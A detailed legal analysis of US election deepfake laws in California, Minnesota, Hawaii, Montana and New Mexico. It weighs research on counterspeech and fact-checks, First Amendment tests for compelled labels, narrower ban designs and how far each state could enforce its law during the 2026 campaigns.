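The evidence only partly supports the courts' trust in counterspeech. Fact-checks can reduce the damage from a political deepfake, but experiments have produced different estimates of how much remains, and a fake video can influence even people who know it is fake. Judges Mendez and Park had little of this research in front of them when they treated counterspeech as a workable alternative to a ban. The newer findings would help a state argue that counterspeech is not enough, but they do not show that a ban would protect voters better.

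### The evidence California offered

California's legislators relied on real examples, especially the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire. The call shows the threat is real, but it is much weaker evidence that counterspeech fails. Bonta and colleagues cited a CNN report from 22 January 2024, the day before the primary, whose headline called the recording fake. Some recipients could have learned the truth before voting. Nobody appears to have measured how many did, or how many stayed home because of the call.

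The state's lawyers also cited a researchers' database of reported political deepfakes, which listed 114 incidents worldwide in January 2024 and more than 400 by late September. Either people were making more deepfakes or the researchers were finding more of them. The count does not measure how many voters saw or believed the fakes.

Both sides hired experts for the final ruling. The state's expert, R. Michael Alvarez (not the defendant in the Medal of Honor case), called deepfakes "sticky", meaning that they keep influencing people who have learned that they are fake. The plaintiffs' expert replied in *Declaration of John W. Ayers* that Alvarez had cited only three experiments on deepfakes themselves, and that none showed this effect. In one, a fake video of a Dutch Christian politician joking about the crucifixion modestly worsened opinions of the politician. According to Ayers, another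 found that a deepfake did not deceive participants, and the third found that deepfakes were no more persuasive than other media. All three tested fakes made in 2020 or earlier.

Ayers, who studies health misinformation at the University of California, San Diego, called these experiments contrived. But his own real-world evidence mostly concerned Community Notes on X, and none of it was about political deepfakes. One study of about 285,000 notes found that adding a note cut reposts by 49% and made authors 80% more likely to delete the post. Another found that 97% of notes about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. In a third, with 1,810 Americans, notes that explained an error raised trust in the fact-check by about five percentage points compared with a simple warning flag.

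These are good results for Community Notes, but they concern sharing, accuracy and trust in the correction. They do not show whether people who have seen a fake bribe video still think worse of the candidate after reading a note. A note also appears only after enough users with differing views have rated it helpful, which is too late for the first viewers, and notes cannot be added to phone calls.

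### Minnesota's experts and the invented studies

In November 2024, Minnesota Attorney General Ellison filed two expert declarations to show that counterspeech could not deal with deepfakes. One came from Jevin West, who directs a misinformation research centre at the University of Washington, and the other from Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication at Stanford.

West wrote in his declaration that the average person finds deepfakes hard to detect. Ellison's lawyers used the declaration to argue that some people influenced by a deepfake will never see the reply. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024), the lawyers for Kohls and Franson answered, "This is true of all speech." They had a point, because Ellison's reasoning would let a state ban almost any lie. Minnesota needed evidence that replies reach or persuade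 fewer people when the lie is a deepfake.

Hancock's declaration seemed to provide some evidence, but two of the studies he cited did not exist. He cited one for the claim that people who know about deepfakes still struggle with them, as Libertarian Guide's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert’s Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law* recounts. He cited the other for the claim that people are more likely to believe a deepfake video than a written falsehood. Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o chatbot model to help draft the declaration. He typed "cite" as a reminder to add a reference, and the chatbot apparently treated the word as an instruction and made up references, according to GovTech. It also gave the wrong authors for a real article.

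Kohls's lawyers pointed out the problem two weeks after the filing. Ellison said his office had not known, and asked to file a corrected version. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024), the lawyers objected that one of the new references, an editorial by Hancock himself, did not support his claim that video is more believable than text either. According to the lawyers, the editorial reported that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, and only speculated that deepfakes might have a greater impact.

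On 10 January 2025 Judge Provinzino excluded Hancock's testimony and rejected the corrected version. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*, she accepted that his mistake was honest and did not object to his using AI for research. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that his citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was particularly troubled that he normally checks the references in his academic articles with software but had not done so here.

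Provinzino admitted West's declaration as general background. She also held that experts may testify about whether counterspeech works against deepfakes, because that is a factual question relevant to tailoring. These rulings did not affect who won, since in her separate injunction order she called the expert opinions "largely irrelevant" because she was ruling on Franson's delay.

Kohls's lawyers wrote that by exposing the fake references they had demonstrated the "continuing vitality of counterspeech". But they were professionals with a strong motive to check every footnote, and the judge had to read their reply, whereas a voter who sees a fake video does not have to read a rebuttal.

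### Is a fake video more convincing than a written lie?

Real experiments have tested both of the claims for which Hancock cited invented studies. On whether video is more convincing than text, they disagree.

In one of the experiments that Ayers discussed, in autumn 2020, researchers showed a nationally representative sample of Americans an imitation Facebook feed. Some of the feeds included an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio recording, a text or a skit by an impersonator. Across this and a related experiment, with 5,724 respondents in total, the video was no more deceptive than the other versions, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. That helps challengers who say that a state has no reason to single out deepfakes. But deepfakes may still deceive many people, since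 written lies can too, and the video was made with tools that are now six years old.

Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could, using only public tools. They then measured whether the videos changed viewers' opinions or gave them false memories. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reported that the fakes could deceive people but might be no more effective than the same misinformation in plain text.

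However, in an experiment with 2,085 participants, fake videos that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for them, while text-only versions did not. Fakes made with ordinary editing did as much damage as AI-made ones. This supports laws like Minnesota's and Hawaii's, which also cover fakes made by other technical means, better than it supports a law limited to AI.

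Newer fakes seem hard to detect. TechBuzz News (2026) reported in June on research at Utah Valley University in which viewers had about an 84% chance of believing a deepfake, even if they thought they were well informed about AI. The researchers did not warn participants that they might see altered videos, so the test was closer to how people encounter deepfakes online than one that asks them to look for fakes. They found no statistically significant difference in how much real and fake videos changed opinions, though that does not prove the effects were equal. The study does not test counterspeech, because participants learned that the videos were fake only after giving their opinions. But it casts some doubt on voter education, since even people who felt well informed believed the fakes.

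### Do warnings and fact-checks undo the damage?

The best evidence for Alvarez's claim that deepfakes are "sticky" appeared after Mendez ruled. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that most participants, including some who said they believed an explicit warning that the video was fake, still relied on it to judge somebody's guilt. An earlier version of the paper, *Seeing is Believing*, describes three experiments in which the person in the video appeared to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

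However, the people confessing were not candidates, and participants judged guilt rather than choosing how to vote. The researchers also could not rule out that the task itself influenced the answers, because people asked about guilt after watching a confession may assume they are meant to take it into account.

Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, described a study in the journal *Communication Research* that did use politicians. In that study, deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted even when viewers suspected the footage was fake, and standard fact-checks did not fully repair the harm. In the experiment with 2,085 participants, by contrast, a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it. Together, the two studies suggest that fact-checks help a good deal but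 cannot be relied on to restore a candidate's reputation completely.

One reason may be that viewers can distrust a deepfake and still blame the politician. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate From Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) asked 601 people to describe in their own words how they reacted to political deepfakes. Those who distrusted the plausible deepfake mostly said it was because the politician was insincere. A candidate would then have to persuade voters who think she lied in a speech that she never gave it.

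Laboratory fact-checks also have an advantage over real ones because researchers make sure that participants see them. To take an invented example, suppose 100,000 voters see a fake and it changes the votes of 5% of them, or 5,000 people. If a denial reaches 40,000 of those viewers and undoes 80% of the effect among them, it wins back 1,600 votes and the candidate still loses 3,400. The same denial could be 80% effective in an experiment but repair only about a third of the damage in this election. A state therefore needs to know how many people a correction reaches as well as how well it works.

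The wording of a warning matters too. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written arguments about public policy. Nearly 95% of the people who saw an AI label believed it, but the messages persuaded them about as much as they persuaded people who saw no label (an estimated difference of 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96). This is not surprising, because a policy argument can be good whoever wrote it. A video of a candidate taking a bribe matters only if it is real, so a label calling it fake might work much better. In two other experiments, with misleading AI-made images, any label made the images less credible, but the words "AI-generated" barely changed people's willingness to engage with them.

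### When warnings discredit real recordings

Warnings can also make people doubt genuine recordings, which would help a politician who wants to deny a real scandal. In two survey experiments, warning American voters about deepfakes made them more likely to think that real political videos were fake, without making them better at spotting fake ones. In a study that 788 people completed, Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, found that falsely calling an authentic political speech misinformation or a deepfake made it less credible but did not change views on the policy it discussed.

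Labels on campaign advertisements may have a similar drawback. Campaigns and Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes research in which AI disclaimers in large type reduced trust in an advertisement, while many viewers did not notice small ones. People less familiar with the technology were more likely to lose trust. That distrust is misplaced if the advertisement is honest and the campaign merely used AI to produce it.

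This evidence counts more against general warnings, such as a public campaign telling voters to beware of deepfakes, than against correcting a specific fake. It weakens the challengers' argument for voter education, which Park listed among Hawaii's alternatives. But a ban might have the same side effect, because a well-publicised prosecution also reminds people that videos can be fake.

### Would this satisfy strict scrutiny?

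Under *281 Care Committee*, a state in the Eighth Circuit must rebut the "generally accepted proposition" that counterspeech may solve the problem. A state could do this better with the 2026 experiments than California did in 2024 with studies of unfounded voter-fraud claims. It could use the experiments to show that people often fail to recognise deepfakes and that corrections may not undo all the damage.

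The state would still have to show that a ban works better than counterspeech, and none of these experiments tests that. A ban does not make a video disappear, and court orders take time, so most of the benefit has to come from deterring people from making fakes. Researchers could test for deterrence by comparing similar races in states with and without deepfake laws, though the comparison would be rough because the laws differ and videos cross state lines.

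If a video can damage a candidate even when viewers know it is fake, as the research found, then so can an obvious parody. A law that prevented all of this damage would have to ban satire, and states have told every court that their laws leave obvious satire alone. States can use the research to explain why denials fail, but they have to justify the ban as a way to prevent deception, not all reputational harm.

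A legislature that wanted a stronger record would first need evidence of how many voters realistic fakes reach. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) shows what such evidence might look like. Most of the deepfakes it found came from low-visibility accounts and reached small audiences, but highly realistic fabricated images, though relatively rare, attracted more engagement than most other political categories. A challenger could cite the small audiences to argue that the threat is modest, while a state could cite the engagement figures to defend a law limited to realistic fakes.

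The legislature would also need experiments that use realistic fakes of candidates, made with current tools. Some participants would see a denial hours or days later, and all would report how they would vote. Timing is probably the states' best argument. Minnesota told Provinzino about a fake endorsement posted on the day of an election in Taiwan. It also told her about a recording, released a few days before an election in Slovakia, in which a candidate seemed to admit rigging the vote. A candidate has little time to answer a fake released that late, but plenty of time to answer one released four months before the election.

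Minnesota may be the first state to present a record of this kind. Provinzino excluded Hancock's testimony only for the preliminary injunction, so Ellison can still offer new evidence before a final decision.

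## Would a labelling rule or a narrower ban survive?

A rule requiring a short notice on paid campaign advertisements has a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, but one requiring satirists to label their jokes probably does not. A narrower ban would address some of the judges' objections, though the narrower it is, the less it adds to defamation law. These are forecasts, because no court appears to have upheld an election deepfake law on its merits, including in Minnesota.

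### Three tests for a compelled disclosure

A labelling rule compels speech, so a judge has to decide how much justification the state needs. The Supreme Court has used three tests for compelled disclosures, and the test a judge applies often decides the case.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a state law to pass. The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026), filed in a challenge to New Mexico's labelling law, quotes the Supreme Court as saying that only one law has ever triggered this test under the First Amendment and passed. Challengers cite *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) to argue that strict scrutiny applies to required labels. In that case, North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of their past collections had reached charities. The Court struck the rule down,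 holding that forcing speakers to include the figure changed their message, even though the figure was true. In a footnote, the Court added that a state could still make fundraisers disclose that they were professionals.

Courts apply a milder test, "exacting scrutiny", to campaign disclosure rules. The state must show a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important interest, and the rule must be narrowly tailored, though it need not be the least restrictive option. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the case that freed corporate spending on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld a federal rule requiring certain political advertisements to state who is responsible for them. The statement had to stay on screen for at least four seconds, even in a ten-second advertisement.

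The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising. A state can make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own services if the disclosure reasonably serves an interest such as preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Political videos are not commercial advertising, so a state can rarely expect courts to apply this test to a deepfake label.

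*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed that a disclosure requirement can fail even the lenient test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centres had to state in their advertisements that they had no medical licence. The Supreme Court found that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment. It refused to apply the lenient test to the abortion notice because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and abortion was a controversial subject. The licence notice failed even under that test, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the requirement was a heavy burden. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed another 29 words from the state, in up to 13 languages.

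### How judges have treated deepfake labels

In his 2025 ruling, Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California refused the state's request to apply exacting scrutiny to the label that AB 2839 required on satire. He reasoned that satire is creative work, so forcing the state's words into it interferes with the satirist's expression. He also wrote that even in campaign finance, laws compelling transparency trigger strict scrutiny. For this he relied on *Riley*, *NIFLA* and *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content.

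Mendez's point about creative work is persuasive, but his statement about campaign finance goes too far. *Citizens United* applied exacting scrutiny to notices in political advertisements, and the Supreme Court has not overruled it. The Ninth Circuit also used exacting scrutiny in *No on E v. Chiu* (2023), when it let San Francisco keep enforcing a rule requiring campaign committees to name their donors' donors in advertisements.

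Mendez also found the label too burdensome under any test. It had to be as large as any other text, so it would often have filled the screen. He compared it to a health warning that San Francisco had tried to require across 20% of each sugary drink advertisement, and that the Ninth Circuit had rejected in 2019. He added that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke".

A legislature can easily change the required size of a label, but not the label's effect on a joke. The Babylon Bee says that satire often depends on the audience believing it at first. That initial belief also worries the state, because some viewers scroll on before they get the joke. California could have replied that Kohls already put the word "PARODY" in his titles without ruining his videos. But a title that a comedian chooses, outside the video, is less intrusive than a label the state requires across the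 picture.

Hawaii's label stated that the media had been manipulated by technical means, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Judge Park's opinion probably adds little on compelled speech, since The Bee's lawyers, who won the Hawaii case, cite Mendez but not Park on the subject in New Mexico. The opinion is more relevant to Mendez's objection that California's label singled out satirists and candidates instead of covering deceptive content in general. Hawaii's label covered nearly everyone, but the law still failed because anyone who left it off faced a criminal ban that Park found far too broad.

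Montana exempted satire, but its label is the hardest on speakers, who must state that AI has "significantly edited" the item and that it shows something that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". According to Drew, Dan Bartel objected in his complaint that this forces speakers to "brand" their own protected speech as false and deceptive. Bartel believed that his picture of Jennifer Carlson with a pride flag made a true point about her vote, so the label would have forced him to contradict his own argument. The label could also be inaccurate, because it always attributes the editing to AI, but the law covers "synthetic" content as well as AI-made content.

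The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute argued that this label would fail even a lenient test because Montana's reasons for it were hypothetical. Judge Watters seems to have decided the case without relying on that argument. AI Challenge Watch summarises her decision as a ruling on content, viewpoint and tailoring, and lists no separate finding on compelled speech.

| Law | What the label must convey | Who must use it | Position in court |
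|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | That someone manipulated the media for satire or parody | Satirists; candidates faking themselves used a similar label | Struck down, partly as compelled speech |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | That someone manipulated the media by technical means | Anyone distributing a covered deepfake | Struck down with the rest of the law |
| Montana, SB 25 | That AI significantly edited the item and that it falsely appears authentic or truthful | People working in "an official election capacity", except for satire | Blocked for two plaintiffs |
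| New Mexico, HB 182 | That AI manipulated or generated the item | Almost anyone who makes a covered political message | Challenge pending in October 2026 |
| California, AB 2355 | That AI generated or substantially altered the advertisement | Political committees | No known ruling |

### How much of the screen a label takes

AB 2839 required the label on a satirical video to be at least as large as the captions, so it could cover 30% of a phone screen for the whole video. Suppose the video is vertical, 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 pixels high, with captions in 120-pixel type. Letters and spaces at that size average about 60 pixels across, so a line with small margins holds 16 characters. The label "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" would then take four lines of 144 pixels each.

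If the video opened with a single eight-letter word filling the same width, the label's letters would have to be as large as that word's, which average 120 pixels across. At that size, the word "manipulated" alone would be 1,320 pixels wide, which is wider than the screen. A video with no other text would avoid the problem, because its label only had to be easy to read.

How much of the screen a label covers depends on the length of its wording as well as its type size. In the same 120-pixel type, Montana's 22-word label would take eleven lines and cover more than 80% of the screen, although Montana has its own size rules. New Mexico requires only an "easily readable" size. In 40-pixel type, its label would fit on two lines and cover 5% of the screen.

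A 5% label is much easier to defend than the 20% warning on sugary drinks. But The Bee argues that "easily readable" is too vague, because text that is legible on a television may not be legible on a phone. Legislators could avoid objections to both size and vagueness by setting a modest fixed minimum. Federal rules for televised campaign advertisements, for example, treat a notice as readable if its letters are at least 4% of the picture's height, stay on screen for four seconds and contrast with the background.

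### Notices that do not depend on a ban

California's AB 2839 and Hawaii's Act 191 banned certain deepfakes but exempted some or all speakers who added a label, so a challenger could attack the label requirement by attacking the ban. AB 2355, which California passed at the same time as AB 2839, requires political committees to include a notice when they use AI in an advertisement but bans no content. No court appears to have ruled on AB 2355 or on any similar notice requirement limited to committees.

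Defenders of the labelling rule have a good case that courts should apply exacting scrutiny. Committees already have to state who paid for their advertisements, and one more short sentence adds little. The notice describes how the committee made the advertisement without calling its message false, and a comedian who posts independently does not have to include it. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court also described disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to broader limits on speech. In *Rio Grande Foundation v. Oliver* (2025), the Tenth Circuit upheld New Mexico's rule that groups disclose the major funders of election advertisements, and even The Bee cites that rule as an example of a law better suited to its purpose.

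Critics can reply that a funding notice shows voters who wants their vote, while an AI notice shows only what software somebody used. A committee might need the notice for generating a sunset behind its own candidate, but not for deceptively splicing real footage by hand. The research on campaign labels suggests that the notice may also make viewers distrust an honest advertisement. Under *X Corp. v. Bonta*, even a pure transparency measure must pass strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech.

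The defenders probably have the better argument on which test applies, because *Citizens United*, unlike *X Corp. v. Bonta*, dealt with political advertisements. If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, California would struggle to defend its law. The Supreme Court noted in *Riley* that the state could publish the fundraisers' figures itself, and a challenger could similarly propose a public register of AI-made advertisements.

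New Mexico may produce the first relevant ruling. On 4 August 2026 The Babylon Bee published a mock travel advertisement for the state. In it, an AI imitation of Justice David Thomson, who faced a retention election in November, announces a ruling against the First and Second Amendments. The Bee refused to add a label and sued a week later. The imitation speaks for about eleven seconds, but the law would require the label to stay on screen for the whole video.

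Like AB 2355, HB 182 punishes people simply for leaving out the label, but it covers much more speech. It applies to ordinary speakers as well as committees, and to almost any public message about a candidate or ballot question that uses AI to show someone, without consent, doing or saying something they did not. It applies even if no viewer is fooled and nobody is harmed. Penalties can reach $1,000 for each violation and $20,000 in total.

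New Mexico's law also explicitly requires the label on satire, so the state cannot easily argue, as other states have, that its law does not affect satirists. Its State Ethics Commission has instead called the suit "baseless" and told Fox News that it has never enforced the rule against political satire. However, according to the complaint, the state's attorney general had concluded that requiring the label on satire and parody was probably unconstitutional. The Washington Times (2026) reported both positions.

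As of 5 October, Judge David Urias had not ruled on The Bee's request for an injunction or the commission's request to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to *Updates on significant disclosure and nondisclosure cases* (Farris, 2026). If Urias rules for The Bee because the label spoils satire, AB 2355 will be largely unaffected. If he holds that every compelled label on political speech must pass strict scrutiny, the notices required of committees could be struck down too. He could also dismiss the case without deciding either point.

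### Requiring proof of harm or reliance

A legislature could require proof that a deepfake caused actual injury or that voters acted on it, which would answer one objection that Mendez, Park and the Eighth Circuit shared.

Requiring likely harm would probably not be enough to save a ban. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute contrasts Montana's law with Michigan's, which requires an intent to harm a candidate and a reasonable likelihood that the deepfake will do so. Michigan's law is narrower, but Judge Mendez called the phrase "reasonably likely" speculative when it appeared in California's AB 2839.

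Causation could also be hard to prove. The Bee relies on *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Kelly* (2021), in which the Tenth Circuit ruled against a Kansas law on entering animal facilities by deception. By The Bee's account, the court thought the harm too remote from the lie, because the law targeted lies that might lead other people to damage property. An election deepfake also causes harm through other people, the voters. Indirect harm cannot always rule out liability, since a defamatory story also harms its victim by changing what other people think. But defamation law has a centuries-old tradition that a claim for lost votes lacks.

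A law that requires proof of harm also nearly duplicates defamation law, which already gives a candidate a strong claim over a fabricated bribe video. Her main difficulty is that courts rarely order speech taken down before a trial and a trial seldom happens before election day, so she may lose the election before she wins damages.

The Bee argues that New Mexico's law has "practically zero constitutional applications" because other laws already cover defamatory and fraudulent deepfakes. That does not follow, since a state may constitutionally apply either of two laws that forbid the same libel. The overlap does help show that the newer law is unnecessary, which matters under strict scrutiny.

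A state could instead make existing remedies faster. For example, it could let a candidate ask a judge to decide within days whether a recording is genuine, without giving the judge any power to ban it. The candidate could then publicise the finding. The recording could still spread, but the finding would give her denial more authority.

### Banning false voting instructions

Mendez suggested a ban on false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. This answers the objection that officials should not judge claims about candidates, and it doesn't require anyone to predict who will win votes. If somebody clones a county clerk's voice to announce that a polling place has moved, a court can look up the address.

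The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute accepts that states can protect the mechanics of an election. It cites *United States v. Tan Duc Nguyen* (2012) and says the Ninth Circuit upheld California laws against interfering with voters in that case. The case began with a letter that warned immigrants in Orange County they could go to jail for voting. The letter was threatening as well as misleading, so the decision may not protect a ban on lies that contain no threat. In the Eighth Circuit, even laws against lies about voting receive strict scrutiny under the August 2026 ruling.

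A ban limited to deepfakes would also be open to challenge because it would outlaw a clone of the clerk's voice but not a forged letter from her office. The Bee makes a similar argument against New Mexico, citing *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court called a law on violent video games "wildly underinclusive" because it did not cover other violent media. A state could avoid this problem by banning false voting instructions in every medium, but its law would then be much like Minnesota's.

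### Punishing only knowing impersonation

A ban could apply only to someone who presents a fake recording as genuine, knows that the candidate never made it and intends voters to believe it. This would protect satirists better than AB 2839's malice requirement did. It would also be less vague, because speakers would not have to guess how a video will affect a race to know whether the ban covers them.

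New Mexico already has an offence close to this. According to The Washington Times, HB 182 separately punishes people who distribute deceptive media within 90 days of an election if they know it misrepresents someone and intend it to mislead voters. The Bee's motion asks the judge to block the labelling rule, not this offence. But New Mexico exempts satire from the offence only if it carries the AI label, which weakens the protection the intent requirement should provide. A prosecutor might argue that a satirist who wants viewers to believe a joke briefly intends to mislead them.

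California had argued that falsehoods meant to deceive and manipulate voters cause a recognised harm. Mendez's broader objection was that this intent is not enough under *Alvarez*. A state would therefore have to persuade a court that impersonating a candidate is itself a traditional legal wrong, or show that a ban on it is narrowly tailored. The second argument looks more promising, because the ban would not cover jokes, honest mistakes or ordinary campaign lies.

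### Letting only the depicted person sue

A law that lets only the person in the video sue, as California's older deepfake law did, would avoid Mendez's objection that AB 2839 allowed almost anyone to act as a "censorship czar".

Letting only depicted candidates sue would not have helped Bartel much, since candidates he had depicted were the ones complaining. A depicted candidate often has the most to gain from silencing a critic, and a lawsuit can disrupt a small committee's campaign even if the candidate loses. Nobody could sue over a fabricated video of a voting machine. The law would also still be content-based and subject to strict scrutiny, because limiting who can sue does not change what it forbids.

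Limiting who can sue works better in combination with the other changes. A law could cover only realistic recordings that the defendant knowingly passed off as genuine, let only the depicted person sue, and require actual injury. Such a law would address nearly all the objections in the California and Hawaii rulings, but it would be so close to defamation law that a challenger would ask why the state needed it. The state's best answer would be that defamation law misses some deepfakes, such as a fake recording of a candidate making a respectable promise that costs them votes. However, the state's argument that the speech is unprotected is weakest for those deepfakes.

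### What legislatures have done

States have kept passing deepfake laws despite the rulings. Three more states had one by June 2026 than a year earlier, and most still rely on labels.

Montana passed SB 25 after Mendez's first order and avoided one of the faults he had found by exempting satire even when it carries no label. Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* also justifies the law by the harm to the candidate rather than the voter, on the ground that a deepfake is "comparable to forcing a person to say or do something" on video. Supporters can therefore argue that the maker of a deepfake puts words in someone else's mouth, which is the same complaint Bartel's side makes about the state's label. The comparison helps Montana explain why a deepfake wrongs a candidate, but the two complaints differ legally because the First Amendment restrains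 governments, not private video makers.

Hawaii moved away from election law altogether with Act 247, a general law on AI imitations. Such a law is harder to portray as an attempt by politicians to protect themselves, but Act 247's exemption for political expression makes it less useful to candidates.

Vermont lawmakers considering S.23, a bill on synthetic media in elections, had Mendez's 2025 ruling in their committee papers by 16 January 2026. The ruling includes his objections to compelled labels and his suggestions for a narrower law, but its presence in the file does not prove that it influenced them.

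Maryland's ban comes close to some of the limits judges have suggested, because it has a harm requirement and allows no private suits. Supporters can present it as a law against deceiving voters rather than offending candidates. Critics can point out that a speaker who intended harm can be guilty even if nobody was hurt. No ruling so far concerns Maryland's law.

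## What could states enforce during the 2026 campaigns, and what did they do?

On 3 November 2026, states could enforce most election deepfake laws against most people. Court orders had largely stopped officials from enforcing California's ban and Hawaii's law. In Montana, only one committee and its treasurer were protected from enforcement, and Minnesota's ban was fully in force. States made little use of these laws. Candidates filed complaints and sent lawyers' letters, and Colorado took one case to a hearing and lost. No state is known to have fined or convicted anyone over a deepfake in the general election campaign.

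### Whom an injunction protects

When a judge strikes down a law, it usually stays in the statute book. The judge orders particular officials not to enforce it, and the wording of that order determines who benefits. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told federal judges to word such orders narrowly.

*Trump v. CASA* concerned President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. Three trial judges had each blocked the order nationwide. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that they had probably exceeded the powers Congress gave federal courts in 1789, and that an injunction should go no further than necessary to give "complete relief" to each plaintiff with standing. The Court did not decide whether the order was lawful.

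A court order that gives one plaintiff complete relief sometimes helps others too. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music at night, because a judge cannot make the music quieter for the plaintiff alone. It is easier to limit an order against a deepfake law to one plaintiff, because an official can leave one committee alone and still pursue another. A satirist might argue that his work depends on strangers reposting it, so an order covering only him would leave them at risk. No court seems to have ruled on that argument in a deepfake case.

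*CASA* still allows class actions, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, but the challengers to deepfake laws appear to have sued only for themselves.

Other speakers can still cite the judge's reasoning, but it does not bind other judges, or even the same judge in a later case. The Supreme Court noted this in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011). Judge Watters's view that Montana's SB 25 probably violates the First Amendment therefore gave other Montanans a good argument against the law, but it did not protect them from enforcement.

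Montana could not enforce its law against Dan Bartel or his committee, O'Neil (2026) reported in *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*. But the state could still have investigated a rival committee that copied one of Bartel's mailers in October 2026, with the same altered photograph and no label. The rival could have cited Watters's opinion and the state regulator's conclusion in August that Bartel's mailers were satire. It could also have sued, and would probably have won. But with a month left before the election, a small committee might have preferred to add the label or drop the picture.

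Ambarian reported after the ruling that Montana voters could see more AI in campaign ads. The order allowed only one committee to publish such ads without a label, so any wider increase would have had to come from campaigns that were already exempt, were willing to use the label, or took the chance that the state would not pursue them.

### What an official risks

An official who enforces a law against someone an injunction protects can be held in contempt of court and fined or even jailed. The official can enforce the same law against anyone else without being in contempt, even if the judge has explained why the law is invalid.

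That second person can sue for damages, but the official would probably not have to pay. Prosecutors have absolute immunity for deciding to bring charges. Other officials, such as election regulators, are liable only if they violate "clearly established" rights, and a single trial judge's ruling rarely establishes a right clearly enough.

The more realistic cost to a state is the winner's legal fees, which came to more than $118,000 in Hawaii. The state may owe those fees only if the challenger wins a final judgment. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who win only a preliminary injunction cannot recover fees if the case then becomes moot. If Montana repealed SB 25 before a final judgment, it might not have to pay Bartel's lawyers.

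A preliminary injunction also leaves the speaker at some risk, because if a higher court reverses it, the state might try to punish what the speaker published while it was in force. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), two justices disagreed about whether a state may do this, and the Court has never settled the point. Bartel was therefore less secure than The Babylon Bee, which had final judgments in California and Hawaii.

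### The position on 3 November 2026

| Law | What court orders or agreements prevented | What remained legally possible |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Enforcement by the attorney general or secretary of state against Christopher Kohls, The Babylon Bee or Kelly Chang Rickert | Enforcement against other speakers; private suits |
| California, AB 2655 | Enforcement by the same two officials against any platform | Suits by candidates and local prosecutors, which platforms could answer with Section 230 |
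| California, AB 2355 | Nothing | Full enforcement of the AI notice on political committees' ads |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Enforcement by the attorney general, the Campaign Spending Commission or Honolulu's prosecutor against anyone | Cases brought by other counties' prosecutors; private suits |
| Montana, SB 25 | Enforcement by the attorney general, the Commissioner of Political Practices or one county attorney against Bartel and his committee | Enforcement against everyone else; private suits |
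| Minnesota, section 609.771 | Nothing | Prosecutions and civil suits over realistic fakes |

The last column lists legal possibilities, some of them unlikely. If California's attorney general had enforced AB 2839 against a fourth satirist, that satirist could have cited Judge Mendez's opinion in court and asked for the same protection. Someone prosecuted by a county in Hawaii could have used Judge Park's opinion the same way. Axios was right in practice to count both states' laws as blocked, although neither order covers every possible case.

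Speakers faced greater legal risk in Montana and Minnesota. A Montana campaign that published an unlabelled deepfake in October risked a complaint and possibly a lawsuit from the candidate depicted. Minnesota's ban applied from 18 September until the election, so anyone who shared a realistic fake of a candidate to influence the vote during that period could face prosecution. However, two federal courts had read the law to exclude clearly labelled parody.

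That leaves 27 of the 31 states with election deepfake laws. New Mexico's labelling rule was under challenge, but Judge Urias had not blocked it as of 5 October. In the other 26, officials could apparently enforce the law as written. Some of those laws would probably fail if challenged. For example, MultiState lists Oregon's law as a ban that applies even to labelled fakes. Oregon is in the Ninth Circuit, so a judge there would have to follow that court's decision in *Imperial Sovereign Court*, under which a content-based law that fails strict scrutiny is invalid on its face. The judge could disregard the rulings from California, Hawaii and Montana.

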